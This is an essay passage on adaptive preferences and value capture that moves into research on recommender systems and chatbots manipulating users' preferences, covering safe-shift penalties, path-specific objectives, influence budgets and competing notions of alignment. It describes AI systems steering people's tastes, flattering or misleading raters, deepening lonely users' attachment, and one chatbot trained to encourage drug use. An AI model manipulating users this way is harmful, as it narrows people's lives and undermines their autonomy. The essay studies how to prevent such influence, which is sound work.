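In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, can't reach them and declares them too green. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the story to ask why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have adjusted to what people can get. A utilitarian would say the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them, even though he doesn't want them because he can't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

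The fox never decides to stop wanting grapes. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, the change happens below awareness and relieves the discomfort of a desire one can't fulfill. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately work on their own desires, as when someone moves to a village without a cinema and sets out to love birdwatching. Elster thought that people who do this tend to value what they can have more highly, while people like the fox devalue what they can't. James had the same worry about those who renounce a good and end up denying that it was ever good.

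In his 1985 lectures *The Standard of Living*, Sen describes a person who is poor, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen agrees that happiness is valuable, but not that it is all there is to doing well. The contentment may be the best thing in this person's life, but it is not evidence that the person needs nothing.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that some of the preferences people actually have are bad grounds for social policy. She relies instead on a list of central capabilities, which are things people should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and being safe from violence. This looks paternalistic, since some women reject items on the list for themselves. Nussbaum answers that the goal is for people to have the capability, whether or not they use it. A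 government should not feed someone who has food and chooses to fast, but it should care about someone who goes hungry because she has no food. One of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed in an abusive marriage for years and formed very firm views about her own safety after she left. A satisfaction survey during the marriage could not have recorded those views.

The philosopher Serene Khader warned in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against concluding that deprived people have poor judgment. A woman who stays with a violent husband may know exactly what is wrong with her marriage, but also that if she left, he would keep the children and nobody in town would rent her a room. Staying may then be the right choice, and better options would help her more than correcting her thinking. Khader does think a preference deserves questioning if it conflicts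 with basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions and would probably change under better ones. But she wants aid workers to treat such a preference as a reason to talk with the person, who may have a good explanation.

Many people seem to share Khader's view. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that respondents often thought she had adapted to her situation but still tended to see her attitudes as rational and free.

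Khader's warning applies to software designers too. If the woman with ten wants drops the garden because tending it would mean giving up the weekly dinner with her sister, she has made a trade-off. A designer applying Elster's idea might mistake that for sour grapes and build an app that keeps reminding her to garden.

### A number in place of a value

Expectations can also narrow when people could easily have what they stop wanting. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European vacation with a friend but wouldn't join her at the opera because it involved too few steps. They canceled dinners when they hadn't met the day's step goal on their Fitbits. The Fitbits gave them a clear score for steps but none for art or friendship, and Nguyen, a philosopher, doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more.

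Nguyen calls this value capture. A person starts with values that are rich or still forming, meets a simplified and usually numerical version of them, and begins to make decisions by that version without adapting it to their own life. Using a number as a tool isn't value capture. Someone who counts steps for three months, asks whether they feel any better, and drops the tracker if they don't is still deciding for themselves. Capture can also leave a person's stated values unchanged. A professor may still say that she cares about truth while she judges each of her articles by its citations, so a survey of her values would miss the change.

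In Nguyen's account, the problem with adopting a ready-made value is that it fits the person poorly. People normally adjust their goals when they notice that they are bored or miserable. Nguyen took up rock climbing and tried to advance through the official grades of difficulty, which brought exhaustion and dread. Nguyen then started looking for elegant climbs instead and came home happy. A climber who had fully adopted the grades as a goal would have treated the dread as one more thing to overcome. Consenting at the start doesn't solve this, because a person who accepts a ready-made value has little say in its details, like someone who clicks "agree" on a software license.

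A wellbeing metric could capture people too. Suppose an app gives a man a calm score every evening, and he notices that it drops whenever his sister phones about their mother's care. If he stops answering her calls, he and the app are both raising the score by narrowing his life. This example is invented, and it is unclear how often this kind of thing happens. Nguyen considers value capture common, but the paper's main case study is law school rankings, which also affect jobs and donations.

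### Checking whether the standard moved

A person who rates their life 6 out of 10 today may not mean what they meant by a 6 a year ago. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists this among the main reasons people distrust such scales. Medical researchers have studied the problem closely because illness often changes how people judge their health.

Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999) gave the usual definition of response shift, a change in what a person's self-rating means. It can happen in three ways. In recalibration, the person's standards change. A man who rates his back pain 5 out of 10 gets a kidney stone, and afterward rates the same back pain 3. In reprioritization, the person's priorities change, as when a golfer who has had a stroke comes to care more about his grandchildren than about golf. In reconceptualization, the person's idea of what is being rated changes. A woman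 who used to think of health as fitness may come to see it as being able to live at home.

How often researchers find response shift depends partly on how they look for it. Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, combined 5,597 results and estimated that a test for response shift finds one about 20% of the time. Where they could calculate a size, it averaged 0.30 standard deviations. They ignored the direction of each shift, so random errors inflate the average instead of canceling out, and the true figure is probably smaller.

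The most common check is the then-test, in which people rate their past again by their present standards. Suppose the woman with the coaching app rates her life a 4 before she starts and a 7 three months later. A researcher then asks her to rate how her life was before the app, and she answers 7. Comparing her two original ratings gives a gain of 7 − 4 = 3 points, but the then-test gives 7 − 7 = 0, so the whole gain would come from a change in her standards.

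King and colleagues developed another check, anchoring vignettes, to compare people in different countries. Respondents rate themselves and several invented people on the same scale. Suppose the woman reads about Ana, who works nights and is in debt, and Ruth, who has a day job and savings. Before using the app, she gives Ana 2, herself 4 and Ruth 7. Afterward she gives Ana 5, herself 7 and Ruth 10. A simple formula shows where she places herself between the two:

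position = (own rating − Ana's rating) / (Ruth's rating − Ana's rating)

This is (4 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.4 before the app and (7 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.4 after it. All three ratings have risen by 3 points, so she still places herself at the same point between the other two.

Vignettes can reverse a survey's conclusion. In 2002, people in two Chinese provinces rated their say in government higher than people in three Mexican ones rated theirs, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party. When these ratings were adjusted using the vignettes, the Mexican respondents ranked higher. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an invented man who can't vote and "suffers in silence".

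Both checks have serious weaknesses. The then-test assumes that people remember their past accurately and judge it by the same standards as their present. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (2015), Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered, and neither assumption held up. Patients changed their standard of comparison more often between the two ratings they gave on the same day (83 times) than between ratings about six weeks apart (70 times). Only 60 of 162 answers about the past matched the period and the state of health that the patient had described at the time, and one man repeated the 5 he had just given for the present.

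People may also misremember the past in a way that makes the treatment look more effective than it was. If the woman assumes that three months of coaching must have helped, she may recall her old life as worse than it was and rate it 2. The then-test would show a gain of 5 points, although her circumstances haven't changed.

Vignettes work only if people judge themselves and the invented characters by the same standard. Suppose the app has persuaded the woman to expect less for herself but not for others. She still gives Ana 2 and Ruth 7, but now gives herself 7, so her position rises from 0.4 to 1.0. Her resignation would then count as real improvement. Ratings of vignettes are also unstable. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) had patients with psoriasis or multiple sclerosis rate the same 16 vignettes twice, three to six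 months apart. Individual ratings changed a good deal, but mostly in no consistent direction, and the researchers came to doubt that vignettes could detect response shift in these patients.

These problems matter because adjusting for response shift often changes a study's results. In *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found 89 studies with enough information to compare results with and without an adjustment. Adjusting changed the size or statistical significance of a result, or a decision based on it, in 61 of them, though it changed a decision in only 7. In one study, teenagers' moods seemed to have worsened, but the then-test showed an improvement. Ordinary scores can also hide a change, since a patient who is getting sicker and expecting less each month can give the same answer every time. This was more common than showing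 a false change, because when an adjustment affected statistical significance, it usually made a nonsignificant change significant.

Even a perfect check would show only that the woman's standards had changed. The golfer's new priorities may be the best thing to come out of his stroke, but adjusting his score could not settle whether they are.

### When wanting less goes well

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were serious and lasting, 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders tend to attribute such answers to adaptation, and they may be wrong because they picture the loss rather than an ordinary day. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) describes the worry that setting aside people's firmly held preferences casts doubt on their rationality. We can argue for better services without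 setting those preferences aside, since a town can owe a wheelchair user a ramp even if she is right that her life is good.

People don't get used to everything, though. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain for years before and after they became disabled. Their wellbeing fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2009) compared patients after surgery that gave them a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste. Those with a permanent colostomy grew more satisfied with life over the following months, while those who might later have it reversed did not. Hope seems to have kept the second group from adapting, but nobody would advise them to give up the reversal to raise their scores.

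Having fewer options can help as well. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), a shop offered tastings of either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Later experiments often failed to find this "choice overload", and when Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) pooled 50 of them, the average effect was close to zero. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) argued that large selections do cause trouble when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. Someone choosing her first pension plan may therefore be grateful for a list of three, while a birdwatcher shopping for binoculars probably wants to see them all.

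Some people narrow their options to protect a goal from their own later choices. In a Philippine trial by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), smokers could put money into an account for six months and lose it if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. Only 11% of those offered the account took it, but smokers who got the offer were still about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't offered it. The difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months. Nguyen acknowledges that many people buy a Fitbit for the same reason, hoping it will take them over a little.

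The best-developed case for a simpler life comes from research on aging. Paul Baltes and Margret Baltes (1990) proposed that people age well through "selective optimization with compensation". They choose fewer goals, put more into those, and find ways around what they have lost. For example, the pianist Arthur Rubinstein played fewer pieces in old age, practiced them more, and slowed down before fast passages so that they sounded faster by contrast. Alexandra Freund and Paul Baltes (1998) found that older Berliners who reported living this way were more satisfied and less lonely, although people in good spirits may find it easier to organize their lives.

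Measured by the fraction of wants satisfied, Rubinstein resembles the woman with the coaching app. He dropped the pieces he could no longer play well, so the share he played well went up. But he used the time he saved to practice the pieces he kept, and he played them better. The woman stopped minding her debts and her night shifts because of the app, but nothing else in her life improved.

### What three theories of wellbeing imply

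Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and the contented but narrowed person is a standard test of their theories. Hedonists think only feelings matter, so they would say the coached woman is better off if she feels better and the feeling lasts. They could still object to the app, either because day shifts would have made her even happier or because her score may not match her feelings. She might rate her life a 7 but spend every night at work exhausted and low.

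On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* says that a preference is satisfied when what the person prefers is actually so, whether or not they know it or feel anything. Someone can therefore score well on a wellbeing survey while their life goes badly on this theory. If the father has stopped asking to go home but still wants to, his desire remains unmet however peaceful he looks. But if he has stopped wanting to go, the theory leaves no objection to the home where he lives now.

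Derek Parfit (1984) imagined an offer to addict someone to a drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm. The person will wake every morning with a strong desire for the drug, and it will always be on the nightstand. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction makes the person's life better, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's life as a whole. Other philosophers count only the desires a person would have if well informed. Either change would probably rule out the drug, but a system that can talk someone out of wanting a garden might also change what she wants from her life as a whole.

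Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, the woman's broken sleep makes her life worse even if she has stopped minding it. But someone has to decide what goes on the list, and if they included variety, Rubinstein would count as worse off for playing fewer pieces.

The three theories agree more in practice than one might expect. If day shifts were available and would have suited her, all three give reasons to think the app served her badly. They disagree more about someone whose circumstances can't improve. A hedonist can welcome that person's contentment without reservation, while an objective-list theorist would say the person's life still lacks something, even if contentment is the wisest response.

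### Four criteria

Philosophers still disagree about how to tell a good simpler life from lowered expectations, but four questions help designers who have to decide now. Would the person endorse the change if they understood it? Can they reverse it? Did they choose it, or did the system? Were better circumstances available?

Endorsement works well as a test in many everyday cases. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that people have preferences about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so a recipe app that removed the dislike would help. They therefore reject attempts to stop recommenders from ever changing people. The test fails for the father in the care home, who can't take in an explanation of why the evenings feel different now, so his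 sons can only guess what he would have said.

Whether a change can be reversed is an unreliable test of whether it was good. A deposit can help a smoker quit because he can't get it back for six months. Being able to go back also matters more than being allowed to. A woman in a nursing home who lets an aide button her cardigan can refuse help on any morning, but her fingers may have grown too stiff to do it herself. Even a change that reverses easily may have been a bad one. Elster thought that an adaptive preference typically disappears once the options return, so a fox who eats the grapes as soon as someone lowers the trellis was never indifferent to them.

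Whether a person chose a change is a poor guide on its own. John and Shelley chose to buy their Fitbits but apparently never chose to rank steps above the opera. A man who loses the use of his legs in a car crash didn't choose that, but he may still build a life he has good reason to value. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest asking people which ways of changing their preferences they would accept. Most would accept practice or a good argument but refuse any method that works only if they don't notice it.

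Elster's chapter opens with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer, which asks for serenity to accept what one can't change, courage to change what one can, and wisdom to know the difference. Availability is about that difference. Rubinstein couldn't make his hands younger, so it made sense for him to want to play fewer pieces. The woman could have had day shifts if her hospital had a vacancy, and the app should have checked before teaching her to accept the shifts she had. In other cases, the answer depends on what other people are willing to do. Wheelchair users in a town without ramps can't get around more easily this week, but the town could build ramps, and it is less likely to if they have all learned to be content staying home.

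The criteria often conflict, as three of these cases show.

| Case | Endorses it | Can reverse it | Chose it | Better circumstances available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, a year after the coaching | Yes | Yes | Chose the app, not the change | Yes, day shifts |
| The man who lost the use of his legs | Yes | No | No | No |
| The smoker with a deposit | Yes | Not for six months | Yes | No, he has tried quitting without one |

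Counting the favorable answers would be a mistake. The woman can reverse her change and had at least some choice in it, while the man can't reverse his. But his contentment seems sound and hers doesn't, because somebody could have fixed what was wrong with her life. The smoker endorses a restriction that he may resent in the third week, and his earlier judgment deserves more weight.

All three endorse what happened to them, but the woman's endorsement is part of the problem. Before the coaching, she would have refused an app that planned to talk her out of half her wants, yet afterward she is glad of it. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender required to respect people's preferences about their preferences might start changing those second-order preferences instead. The sessions that raised her score may therefore also have produced her approval.

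Relying on her earlier judgment would not solve this, because people also outgrow their objections. A teenager who would have refused to be turned into an opera lover may later thank the teacher who did it. A more informative test is to tell the woman how the change came about, for instance that the app was rewarded whenever she stopped wanting something, and see whether she still holds her new view. It would also help if she spent a month away from the app before anyone asked her. Neither step is foolproof, since a year of coaching may have changed how she reacts to such news.

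Availability is harder for the app to fake. The app can influence whether she approves of the change, feels able to go back, and remembers the change as her own idea. But talking to her can't change whether the day shift has a vacancy, and her sister can phone the hospital to check.

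## Training penalties for changing the person

No one can check on every user of an app individually, so researchers have tried to build protection against unwanted change into training. One method subtracts a penalty when a system moves people away from the tastes they would otherwise have had. Another doesn't count reward the system gets by changing people. Designers can also shorten the system's planning horizon or set a fixed limit on its influence. Recommenders have traditionally used short horizons, so that method is already in everyday use. The papers that propose the other three methods report no trials on real users.

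### Subtracting a penalty for changed tastes

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The method uses records of the sets of items that older recommenders showed and the items that users picked. A neural network estimates each user's current preferences from the start of their record. A standard choice formula, which assumes that people usually pick what they value more, then predicts the user's next pick from this estimate. Nobody can check the estimated preferences directly, so training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the real ones.

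The network can then replace real users in a simulation. The new recommender offers a slate of items, the network predicts which one the user would pick, and the program adds both the slate and the pick to the record and repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of users' tastes under the new recommender. Two more networks handle people whom an older recommender may already have changed. One estimates a user's likely starting tastes from their later picks, and the other uses that estimate to predict what their tastes would have become with a different recommender.

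The company also chooses a safe shift, a course of preference change that it trusts. The penalty is

*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user picks, *u*ₜ is the user's preferences, and *u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what those preferences would have been on the safe course. E is an average over chance. *D* adds up how much more the picked items please the user than they would have pleased the same person on the safe course. Training maximizes engagement minus ν × *D*, where the designer sets the weight ν.

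In the five-session example, steering earns 39 in total, compared with 30 for leaving the user alone. The last four sessions earn 9 each but are worth only 3 each by the user's original tastes, so *D* is 4 × 6 = 24. With the penalty, steering earns 39 − 24ν, which is less than 30 once ν exceeds 0.375. Over more sessions, ν must be larger to prevent steering, but never more than 0.5. At 0.5, each later session earns 9 minus a penalty of 3, the same 6 as a session with the user left alone, so the system never recovers what it lost in the first session.

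The formula can miss a narrowing of interests because it covers only what the user picks. Suppose someone starts with preferences of 0.6 for both cooking and history, then sees only cooking videos. Their interest in history fades to 0.1, while their interest in cooking stays at 0.6. Each cooking video is worth 0.6 under both the old and new preferences, so *D* is zero even though the person has lost most of their interest in history. Carroll and colleagues say designers could use another measure of distance. One that compared the full lists of preferences would detect this change.

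### Which changes count as safe

The simplest definition of a safe shift allows no change from the user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, and they don't want a system that actively tries to keep people as they are. They instead propose comparing the user's changes with how someone would change if they could see all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers substitute a user who gets random recommendations.

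A random feed at least has no goal, but it is an odd stand-in for life without a recommender. Someone with no video feed would ask a friend what to watch, or go to bed, rather than watch random videos. The idea is even harder to apply to a chat assistant, since nobody develops naturally by reading random replies.

The experiment used both baselines. Training scored the recommended items by three sets of preferences, weighted equally: those users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have had with random recommendations. The table compares the resulting recommender with the original long-horizon recommender on simulated users.

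| Preferences used to judge the items | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, penalty | Myopic, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at each moment | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| Held at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| With random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 3.10 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 12.90 |

The penalty kept users' tastes much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which leaves the penalized long-horizon recommender below even the unpenalized myopic one, at 5.71. The higher sum isn't independent evidence that users were better off, because the penalized training maximized that sum.

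The penalized long-horizon recommender also chose items that were worth more by users' starting preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). Measured from the starting preferences, *D* is therefore −0.93, and the penalty becomes a bonus for satisfying users' old preferences. A user whose tastes have changed, such as someone who has outgrown superhero films, could reasonably object to this.

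A real company would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers trained the penalized recommender entirely on simulated picks from the network, its true sum was still 15.52. But the network overestimated the value of the unpenalized recommender. Its estimate was 1.28 by starting preferences, when the true value was −0.08, and 2.05 by random drift, when the true value was −1.09. The network ranked the two recommenders correctly, so a company could use it to choose the better one, but its estimates might also lead the company to believe that a harmful recommender was fine.

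The network also depends on the choice formula, so it would treat the extra 45 minutes that autoplay kept a man watching as a sign of what he likes. A penalty based on that estimate would protect his susceptibility to autoplay along with his tastes.

### Giving no credit for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive to change the person instead of outweighing it with a penalty. It calls part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers would not have to decide which beliefs are good, because the system would ignore any reward that came from changing them.

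The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The protected agent evaluates each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so pushing gains nothing and it goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. (Its reward doesn't cover rescues.)

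To build such an agent, the designer draws a diagram with arrows from the agent's action to everything it affects, and from there to the reward. The designer then deletes every path from the action to the delicate part and gives that part the values it would have had anyway. These values can come from simulating a policy the designer trusts, or from a rule for how the delicate part usually develops. The crudest option is to hold the delicate part at its current value.

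With the user's current tastes held fixed, five narrow sessions are worth 15 and five broad ones 30, so the recommender gains nothing by steering the user at any horizon, and there is no penalty weight to adjust. If a friend later gets the user interested in the narrow material, the recommender can serve it, whereas a penalty based on starting preferences would still apply.

However, a system with no incentive to change people may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning unlikely to be harmed by actions that aren't aimed at it. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. This argument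 is weaker for someone whose only long conversation each day is with a companion app, since fewer other influences may counter it.

Tastes changed in their own simulation, where ten types of users read ten types of articles and grew more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the program replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Ignoring the reward from changed tastes slowed the drift in tastes without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But the drift continued, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An older method by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020), which moves recommenders between groups of users during training, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

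The designer also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, users' tastes counted as delicate but their loyalty to the service didn't, on the assumption that it is fine to earn loyalty by serving people well. If the makers of a companion app made the same choice, the app would keep its full incentive to deepen a lonely user's attachment. The method also requires observing beliefs and tastes well enough to model them. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify how much reward came through the delicate part, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

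### Shorter horizons

Shortening the horizon requires no model of the user, but it still permits clickbait and accidental drift, and it can rule out influence that people want. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that during training, a system can't carry out influence that takes more steps than its horizon, whether that is manipulating someone's preferences or teaching them a complex concept. For example, a tutoring app trained to maximize tonight's rating isn't rewarded for assigning a dull exercise that the student needs for next month's lesson.

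Designers can also lengthen a horizon without meaning to. Suppose a company trains five recommenders to win the next click, runs them for a year and keeps the one with the most clicks. None of the five plans ahead, but the company has selected for whatever raised clicks over the year, including any changes in users that had that effect. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, copying the best recommenders creates the same kind of incentive, and they applied their protection to the scores used to choose which ones to copy.

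### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI systems will change people and propose to limit how much. At each step *t*, they compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline. The distance between the two, Δₜ, must never exceed a cap, δ, and the sum of the distances must not exceed a budget, *B*.

Suppose a feed moves a user's interest in politics 0.1 further above the baseline each week. Over four weeks, the distances from the baseline are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If the cap on the distance in any week is 0.3 and the budget for the total is 2, the feed exceeds the cap in the fourth week with half its budget left.

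Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula doesn't, because Δₜ is the total distance from the baseline, not the change since the previous step. A feed that moved the user by 0.3 in the first week and then stopped would satisfy the cap, although it moved her three times as fast. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the difference between one week's distance and the next. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If a recipe app makes someone like mushrooms slightly more, a shift of 0.1, the app will have used up its whole budget after 20 weeks, even if that person is delighted.

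The distance also compares averages, so it can miss large changes in individual users if a designer calculates those averages over many users. A feed that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right could leave the average unchanged. A chatbot that encouraged drug use in 2% of its users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, would hardly change the average.

Designers could correct all of these faults. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch and leave the cap, the budget and the distance measure open. Their suggestion that the baseline should depend on the setting is more useful. For an educational app, they propose comparing students with what those students would have become under a human tutor.

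### Which version of the person decides

Each of these methods judges a system by some version of the user, such as the one who first opened the app or the one who would have existed without it. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues formalized that choice mathematically. The usual model of an AI system's task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores every step. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds the cognitive states a person can be in, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in.

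A person can then give the same event different scores at different times. They can also score events that would happen to them in another state of mind. For example, a sober person might object to a bar that would keep serving them once they were drunk. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the designers must decide which of the person's scores count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, which they call notions of alignment. The table applies them to the five-session example, on the assumption that the user's tastes would have stayed the same without steering and that she would rate a broad session 4 once her tastes had narrowed.

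| Notion | Who judges | Steering | Leaving her alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | 39 | 30 |
| Final reward | The user at the end | 45 | 30 |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | 15 | 30 |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have been without the system | 15 | 30 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with no influence allowed | Forbidden | 30 |
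| Myopic reward | The user now, for one session | 3 | 6 |
| Privileged reward | A version the designers choose | 15 or 45 | 30 or 20 |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Vetoed | Allowed |

Real-time and final reward both favor steering. Final reward is more dangerous because it favors steering even over a single session, which the changed user would rate 9 instead of 6. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward. Raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

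Most of the other notions protect the user here but fail in other cases. Maximizing initial reward, for example, can lock people into the standards they started with. In one of the paper's examples, Charlie starts talking to a therapy chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximizes reward by his initial standards would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

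Initial reward can also lead an assistant to push people into changes they will hate. Derek, an example the paper adapts from Parfit, longs to be a poet although the life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant scored by his original ambition does best by talking him into becoming a poet and keeping him writing after he has come to loathe it. Natural shifts reward can produce the same misery, and using it means giving up on helping anyone become wiser than they would have been alone.

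Constrained real-time reward avoids all this by forbidding influence, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is a little more permissive. It allows influence if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it rejects any policy if an alternative would be better for one version and no worse for the others. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more, even on evenings when she knows she will object. ParetoUD rules out the nudge because Diana, when tired, would rate it below inaction, so the trainer leaves her on the couch.

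Diana's case has exactly the same mathematical structure as that of Bob, whom a recommender turns into a conspiracy theorist. Each objects to the first push, then changes and welcomes every later one. A rule based only on the states, actions and scores therefore can't privilege the energized Diana without also privileging Bob the conspiracy theorist. It must prescribe pushing both or neither, although most people would want the trainer to help Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone.

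This problem is deeper than the individual flaws of the eight notions. Those flaws suggest that a ninth notion might do better, but one that used the same information couldn't tell Diana from Bob either. Designers can add information, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on how much the model leaves out. They doubt that anyone could record everything relevant. That may be too pessimistic for practical purposes, since it would help a great deal just to know that Diana had signed up for a trainer and that Bob had never asked for conspiracy theories.

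### When change is the aim

Education, therapy and recovery from addiction all aim to change people, so they are hard tests for any penalty on change. Suppose a woman starts learning Portuguese with an app that also recommends films. At first she would rate an evening with a Portuguese film 2 and one with an English film 6. A year later she rates the Portuguese film 8 and the English one still 6. With her starting preferences as the baseline and a weight of 0.5, the Portuguese film counts as 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5, so the app recommends the English one even though she now prefers the Portuguese one. This is the same weight that protected the other user from narrow videos at any horizon.

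The penalty applies to preferences, not skills, so it wouldn't stop the app from teaching her verbs. But good teachers often change what their students enjoy. Kanwal and Tran's human-tutor baseline handles this better, because it wouldn't penalize the app for inspiring a love of Portuguese films that a tutor would also have inspired. A school could measure this baseline by randomly assigning students to a tutor or the app. However, the budget would still penalize an app that inspired its students more than the tutors did.

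Removing credit for change causes trouble in therapy. A man who is afraid of flying may have to spend an unpleasant evening imagining takeoff so that he is less afraid next month. If the designers treat his fear as delicate and hold it fixed when calculating the score, the exercise counts as unpleasant with no later benefit, so the chatbot will score higher by soothing him every night. They could instead leave his fear unprotected and protect his political views and his attachment to the chatbot. That seems manageable for a single phobia, but much less so for someone who comes to therapy unsure what is wrong.

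Most of the baselines fail in cases of addiction. A heavy drinker starts with a strong preference for alcohol, and without help he may come to want it more. Under ParetoUD, the version of him that craves a drink has a veto. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is not enough when they are already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

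Ashton and Franklin object that neither the safe-shift penalty nor path-specific objectives account for whether people want to change, so either could trap someone in a preference they want to lose. Embarrassment about a preference isn't enough to show that someone wants to lose it, because a person can wish they didn't enjoy reality shows and still have no desire to give them up. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender explain how an item might change someone and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The recommender would have to predict how the item will change that person, and so far Carroll and colleagues have shown only that a network can forecast such changes in simulated users.

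A recovery app has an easier task, because the drinker can say at the start what he wants to change. The designers could use his request as the safe shift. The penalty would then apply to a whiskey advertisement for as long as he still enjoyed it, but not to his losing the taste for whiskey. It would still apply if he lost interest in his friends, provided that the designers compared all his preferences and not just his picks. They should record the request before the first session, so that the app can't have influenced it. If he says in the third month that he has changed his mind, as Alice did about junk food, he could be relapsing, or he could have good reason to think he can now manage a glass of wine at his daughter's wedding. The designers would have to decide in advance how much his original request should bind him.

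## Rewarding what people are still able to do

Designers who penalize changes in preferences still have to decide which version of a person to trust. Some researchers avoid that decision by rewarding a system for what a person is able to bring about, whatever the person turns out to want. Such a system would only have to keep the drinker able to act on either his first request or his later change of mind, without settling which one represents him.

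### Measuring control in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this ability in 2005 and named it empowerment. In ordinary speech the word covers confidence, rights and money, but here it means how much a person's available actions can determine what happens next. If *A* is a sequence of actions and *S*′ is the state of the world afterward, a person's empowerment in the current state *s* is

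*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

where the maximum is over every possible way of choosing among the actions. *I* is mutual information, which is how many bits an observer learns about the later state by finding out what the person did. It equals *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*), the observer's uncertainty before learning the actions minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. *H* is the same entropy that researchers use to measure variety in listening.

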